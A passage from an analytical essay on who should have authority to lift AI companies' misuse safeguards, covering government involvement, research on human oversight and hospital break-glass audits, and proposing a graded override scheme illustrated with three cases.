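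Even the judge who ruled against the government accepted that the Department may choose its suppliers. If it had bought a different model, the Department and the company would each have kept control over their own part in the work. Penalising the company in its dealings with other customers goes much further, because any supplier that sees this may drop a limit it believes is necessary.

### Withdrawing models and testing them first

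The government has also used its power in the opposite direction. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Until Anthropic restored them on 1 July, no reviewer at the company could have given the penetration tester access to either model, however good her evidence was.

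An executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Lawfare analysis concludes that the arrangement works like a licensing system. A request is harder to challenge in court than an order because there may be no formal decision to review. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

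Testing before release could still be valuable, because government specialists may find a dangerous ability that the company missed, and fixing it then is easier than withdrawing a model people already use. But officials will take much of the blame for an attack they failed to prevent and very little for research they delayed, so they have the same reason as immigration officers to become too strict.

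### How far public authority should reach

Legitimacy is the best reason to give governments a role. Misuse safeguards protect outsiders, such as the hospital's patients, who have no vote at Anthropic or OpenAI. Elected governments answer to them, at least in principle, and can make one rule for every company. Without such a rule, a careful company may lose customers to a less careful one.

Governments also know things that companies don't. An intelligence agency may know that a security firm with a clean registration is a front for a foreign military, which a reviewer couldn't learn from public records. This knowledge is most useful in vetting applicants, where one fact can settle the case. It is less useful for deciding whether a classifier has wrongly flagged a harmless log.

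The events of 2026 also show the risks. The district court found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. A government that can punish a company for its opinions can also press it to grant exemptions to political allies or refuse them to opponents. It could do this without a formal order, and each exemption or refusal would look like an ordinary vetting decision.

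Courts may not correct such abuses quickly, or at all. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the Department's designation, it was reluctant to manage military procurement during an active conflict. Anthropic says in its rehearing petition that the later ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That is Anthropic's side of the dispute, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security. An applicant refused on classified grounds would also have far less money for lawyers than Anthropic.

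These objections are strongest when a government lifts limits on its own use. It is then both the customer and the approver, and the people at risk may never learn of the decision. An independent inspector or a court with access to classified material could provide some check. The power to demand stricter safeguards needs different checks, such as published reasons and an expiry date, because a mistaken demand affects every honest user at once.

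The government's easiest role to defend is helping to vet private users, as long as its advice doesn't become a secret veto. The company could require the agency to put any objection in writing and let a security-cleared reviewer outside the agency examine the evidence. If the tester's firm were refused because an agency had confused it with another company of the same name, that reviewer might be the only person able to notice the mistake.

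## Proposed divisions of override authority, tested on three cases

Governments can help with vetting, but someone still has to answer the penetration tester's request the same day. There are five main positions on who that should be.

The argument for giving override authority to trained frontline staff is that they can act quickly. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, executives at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, argue in a piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a company should decide what human oversight is for before choosing who provides it. For a customer service chatbot, they would pick experienced service staff with authority over specified matters such as refunds. But a wrong refund costs only the company money, whereas a wrongly lifted safeguard can hurt strangers, and impostors try the support desk first. Supporters can answer that this objection only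 limits which decisions agents should make. If an agent can only restore ordinary accounts, an impostor who fools the agent gains little that he couldn't get by opening a new account.

A specialist team has time to phone the hospital, is small enough to apply one set of criteria, and has no sales target. Its weakness is delay, as the Philadelphia drug trial showed. Delay is partly a staffing problem, since keeping one specialist on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time employees once leave is included.

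Customers' administrators know who is working on which contract, but some customers are criminals, and even an honest administrator has little reason to think about people outside the firm. The usual solution is for the AI company to decide what a standing exemption covers and for the administrator to choose only who uses it, roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic do now.

Outside reviewers have no product to defend, but they are slow, and they may apply a faulty rule, as the Dutch Council of State did. Both problems shrink if the outside body hears disputes about bans, audits samples of past decisions, and has the right to criticise the rule itself.

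Some people would let nobody override safeguards against the worst harms. An attacker would then gain nothing by deceiving, bribing or threatening a reviewer. The earlier calculation also favours refusing when one mistake could kill thousands, even if nearly every applicant is honest. Critics can point out that classifiers flag text that looks like weapons work, and that hospital microbiologists write a lot of it. The best reply is to let somebody decide that a question about a test result isn't a request for help making a pathogen more dangerous, while letting nobody authorise such help. Whoever makes that decision has real authority, so very few people should be allowed to make it.

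### Green's objection to all five

Green (2021), who also ran the bail experiments with Chen, would probably object to a company starting by choosing among these positions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 laws, court rulings and guidance documents on human oversight, by which Green means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress the official's discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input.

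He found two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, most research suggests that people can't do this job. Second, because policymakers assume they can, the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt.

Giving people authority to override a system also shifts blame onto them when it fails. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The technology's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the people who chose the system are more responsible. An AI company could likewise blame a support agent for failing to lift a block that its classifier should never have imposed.

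Green would first require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight improves decisions. He suggests testing the oversight with members of the public, then with practitioners, and monitoring it once the system is running. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. If officials don't trust an algorithm without many overrides, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it. In some cases he would object even to perfect overseers, because they would make it harder to oppose a system that is unjust even when accurate.

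His argument is weaker against an override that depends on a verified fact. Most of his evidence concerns people second-guessing a prediction, and he acknowledges that the Allegheny screeners caught many of their program's errors. Stopping is also harder for an AI company, because a welfare agency that drops an algorithm can go back to relying on caseworkers, while a company that drops a misuse classifier must release the model without it or withhold the model.

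The order of work he proposes still makes sense. A company should measure how often the safeguard is wrong, and use test appeals to show that reviewers improve on its decisions, before relying on those reviewers. Democratic approval is harder to copy, since no electorate oversees Anthropic or OpenAI. An independent audit with published results would be a partial substitute.

### How an exception becomes routine

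Hospitals have long used a power much like an override, called break-glass access, which lets clinicians open patient files that the system would normally keep closed to them. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains that clinicians need this power because care is unpredictable and, in a crisis, getting the information matters more than privacy.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions. Staff used them so often and so widely that they were not really exceptions. Checking the log for misuse wasn't feasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons were uninformative or came from a preset list.

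Norway's national auditor found similar problems at four hospital trusts in 2014. According to Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, staff had to give a reason for opening a file outside their normal access, but the software accepted any word or even a single character. Staff at Oslo University Hospital looked up records more than 100 million times a year. The University Hospital of North Norway carried out 45 log checks in three years. When one employee there gave a reason for opening a file, colleagues could also open it for the next 24 hours. The auditor concluded that a trust would catch a snooping employee almost by chance.

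Override records are easy to misread, as an Australian example shows. PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk* quotes the national auditor's finding that emergency use of My Health Record, the national system of patient records, rose from 80 instances in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and that only 8.2 percent were "as intended". *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019) explains that 8.2 percent was the share involving records with access controls, so about 17 of the 205 overrides concerned a restricted record and the other 188 had no restriction to lift. Confusion or habit probably explains many of those 188, though the 8.2 percent figure alone could suggest mass snooping.

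Managers often didn't know that emergency access was being used. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Handling of personal information* (2024) surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had used it in 2022, according to the system's logs. Of those that answered, 65 percent said they hadn't used it. Only 28 percent said they recorded each use, and fewer than 13 percent reviewed their access logs.

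An AI company that asks for a reason for each override therefore has to employ someone to read the reasons. It should also treat a hundred similar overrides as a sign that the classifier is wrong. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in their log were a useful starting point for redesigning access so that staff wouldn't need the exception. Removing a needless barrier also works. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* advises hospitals to put the extra step only on the records of employees who ask for it.

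### Limits on the power

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers several ways to restrict overrides. Separation of duties includes keeping the people who administer access from also running the audits. Dual authorisation, or two-person approval, is mainly meant to reduce the risk from insiders. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. It also describes an audited override, which people in named roles may use only under conditions the organisation has defined, such as a threat to human life. The catalogue sets out good practice and doesn't measure how well each control works.

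An AI company can add limits of its own. It can have reviewers give a one-line reason whether they lift a block or keep it. An exemption can name the people, the model and the kind of work it covers, and it can expire. If an exemption for a two-week test stays open for a year, a thief has 26 times as long to steal it.

A single case record stops applicants from shopping for a lenient reviewer, and blind review of a sample shows whether reviewers agree. The company can use both limits if it applies them to different tasks. The person who decides an appeal should see the case history, including the earlier decision, while the person who checks consistency should see only the evidence that the first reviewer had.

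The company then needs a measure of agreement. Suppose two reviewers independently decide the same 100 appeals:

| | Second reviewer lifts | Second reviewer keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer lifts | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| First reviewer keeps | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 files, which sounds good. But two people who each lifted 90 percent of blocks at random would both lift 81 percent and both keep 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 files by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

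kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers achieved only a third of the possible improvement over chance. At least one reviewer wanted to keep the block in 16 cases, and they agreed in only four. If each had lifted half the blocks and they had still agreed on 88 files, kappa would have been 0.76.

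A sample of 100 files is also too small to learn much from, because the plausible range for this kappa runs from about 0 to 0.7. The company would need several hundred files. Kappa measures only how consistently reviewers decide, so two reviewers who wrongly accept the same forged letters will still agree perfectly.

### A graded arrangement

Each of the five positions is most convincing for a different size of harm, so a company could combine them:

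| Harm if a reversal is wrong | Who can lift the safeguard | Target time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, such as restoring an ordinary account | A trained support agent | One working day | Normal safeguards stay on |
| Moderate, such as help with an ordinary web security test | One specialist on duty | Four hours | The client confirms; access ends with the contract |
| Serious, such as diagnostic work on a dangerous infection | Two specialists, whom software assigns | One hour in an emergency | Named task only; an auditor reads the log next day |
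| Catastrophic, such as making a pathogen spread more easily | Nobody | None | No exemption covers it |

Administrators would distribute exemptions the company had already approved, and an outside body would hear appeals against bans the company had upheld. If reviewers lifted more than, say, a fifth of the contested blocks in one category, the team that builds the classifier would have to investigate.

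The security incidents are good evidence for confirming a claim with its source, and the hospital audits are good evidence that unread logs achieve little. The case for two approvers is based on standards and reasoning rather than a trial. The target times, the one-fifth trigger and the boundaries between levels are judgements, and a company should change them once it has its own figures. Refusing every override at the top level is also a judgement, about how much harm a very rare mistake could do.

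### The banned student

A student on a security course works through the set exercises with an AI model. The classifier repeatedly flags her, and the company bans her account four days before her coursework is due.

A support agent decides by the end of the next working day. The agent compares the flagged requests with the exercises on the course's website, and checks that none names a real target and that the account has no earlier ban. Anything more worrying, such as a threat of violence, goes to a specialist. The log records the flagged requests, the agent's reason and the version of the classifier, so that if 40 classmates have the same problem, somebody can fix it for all of them at once.

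An impostor who tells the same story gets an account with every normal safeguard in place, which is probably about as useful to him as a new one unless the company is good at stopping banned users from returning. The bigger danger is someone who wants to read this student's private conversations, so the agent can restore the existing login but can't change the e-mail address or reset the password.

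If she is refused, she loses the saved work and some of her time before the deadline, though another company's model could probably help with the exercises. She can ask a specialist for one further review and then go to the outside body. That body will probably answer after the course has ended, which is a good reason to get the first decision right.

### The tester with a deadline

The safeguard blocks the penetration tester on Thursday afternoon, and her contract with the hospital ends on Friday night. Her firm has never applied for an exemption.

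The specialist on duty has four hours. The specialist looks up the hospital's switchboard number rather than using the one on the tester's letter, and asks the head of security to confirm the tester's name, the portal and the dates. The specialist also checks that the tester's firm exists and that the request comes from the firm's account. If everything fits, the tester gets help with testing web applications until midnight on Friday.

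The scope is less narrow than it looks, because the model can't identify whose login page it is helping to test, and the same steps would work on any portal with the same flaw. The company therefore has to log her requests and the hospital's confirmation, look for signs of a different target, and have someone outside the specialist team read the file afterwards. An impostor would need to fool the hospital or have an accomplice there, and would gain about a day and a half of help with one kind of attack, which could still be enough to break into a system.

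If the company refuses, the flaw may stay open and patients' records may stay exposed, unless she can finish the check by hand. Her deadline is a reason to review her request sooner, but it isn't evidence that she is honest, so the standard of proof should stay the same. If nobody at the hospital answers, she doesn't get the exemption. Some honest testers will lose out under this rule, but the experience of Twitter and Clorox suggests the rule is worth having. It is uncertain whether a specialist can reliably make these checks in four hours, and Anthropic allows far longer for its own vetting.

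### The microbiologist in an outbreak

On a Saturday night, six patients at a small hospital have the same bloodstream infection, and the usual drugs aren't working. The hospital's microbiologist has sequenced the bacterium. She asks an AI model which resistance genes it carries and which drugs might still work, but the biology classifier blocks the request. Neither she nor the hospital has applied for access.

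Two specialists, at least one with training in biology, review the case together because approving it one after the other would take longer. They aim to decide within an hour, and a less capable model answers what it safely can in the meantime. They call the hospital on its published number, speak to the manager on duty and look up her professional registration. They also try the public health agency's emergency line, because they can confirm an outbreak more easily than a stranger's intentions.

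If the hospital confirms her account, they allow 24 hours of help with reading the sequence, choosing drugs and stopping the infection from spreading on the ward. They can't allow help with making the bacterium more resistant or more contagious, whatever reason she gives. The log includes the whole conversation and who confirmed what. An auditor from another team reads it the next day, and the hospital's management gets a notice, which would expose anyone impersonating the microbiologist.

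An impostor who got through would learn about resistance in a bacterium he could already describe. Much of that information is in textbooks, but some of it could help someone who wanted a strain that doctors couldn't treat. A refusal could lead to deaths, because a patient with a bloodstream infection may not survive a day on the wrong drug. The number of deaths depends on what the model adds to the advice of infectious disease consultants and the national reference laboratory, whom the doctor should be calling anyway.

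Some questions could help with either treatment or a weapon. She might ask which mutation would make the last working drug fail, so that the laboratory can watch for it, but an attacker would ask the same question. Under this arrangement, the specialists should refuse to unlock the answer and refer her to the reference laboratory, where scientists can check her sample and discuss the answer under supervision. No study settles whether that is the right choice. It accepts a possible delay for six patients to avoid a small chance of harming far more people, and a doctor on that ward could reasonably disagree.
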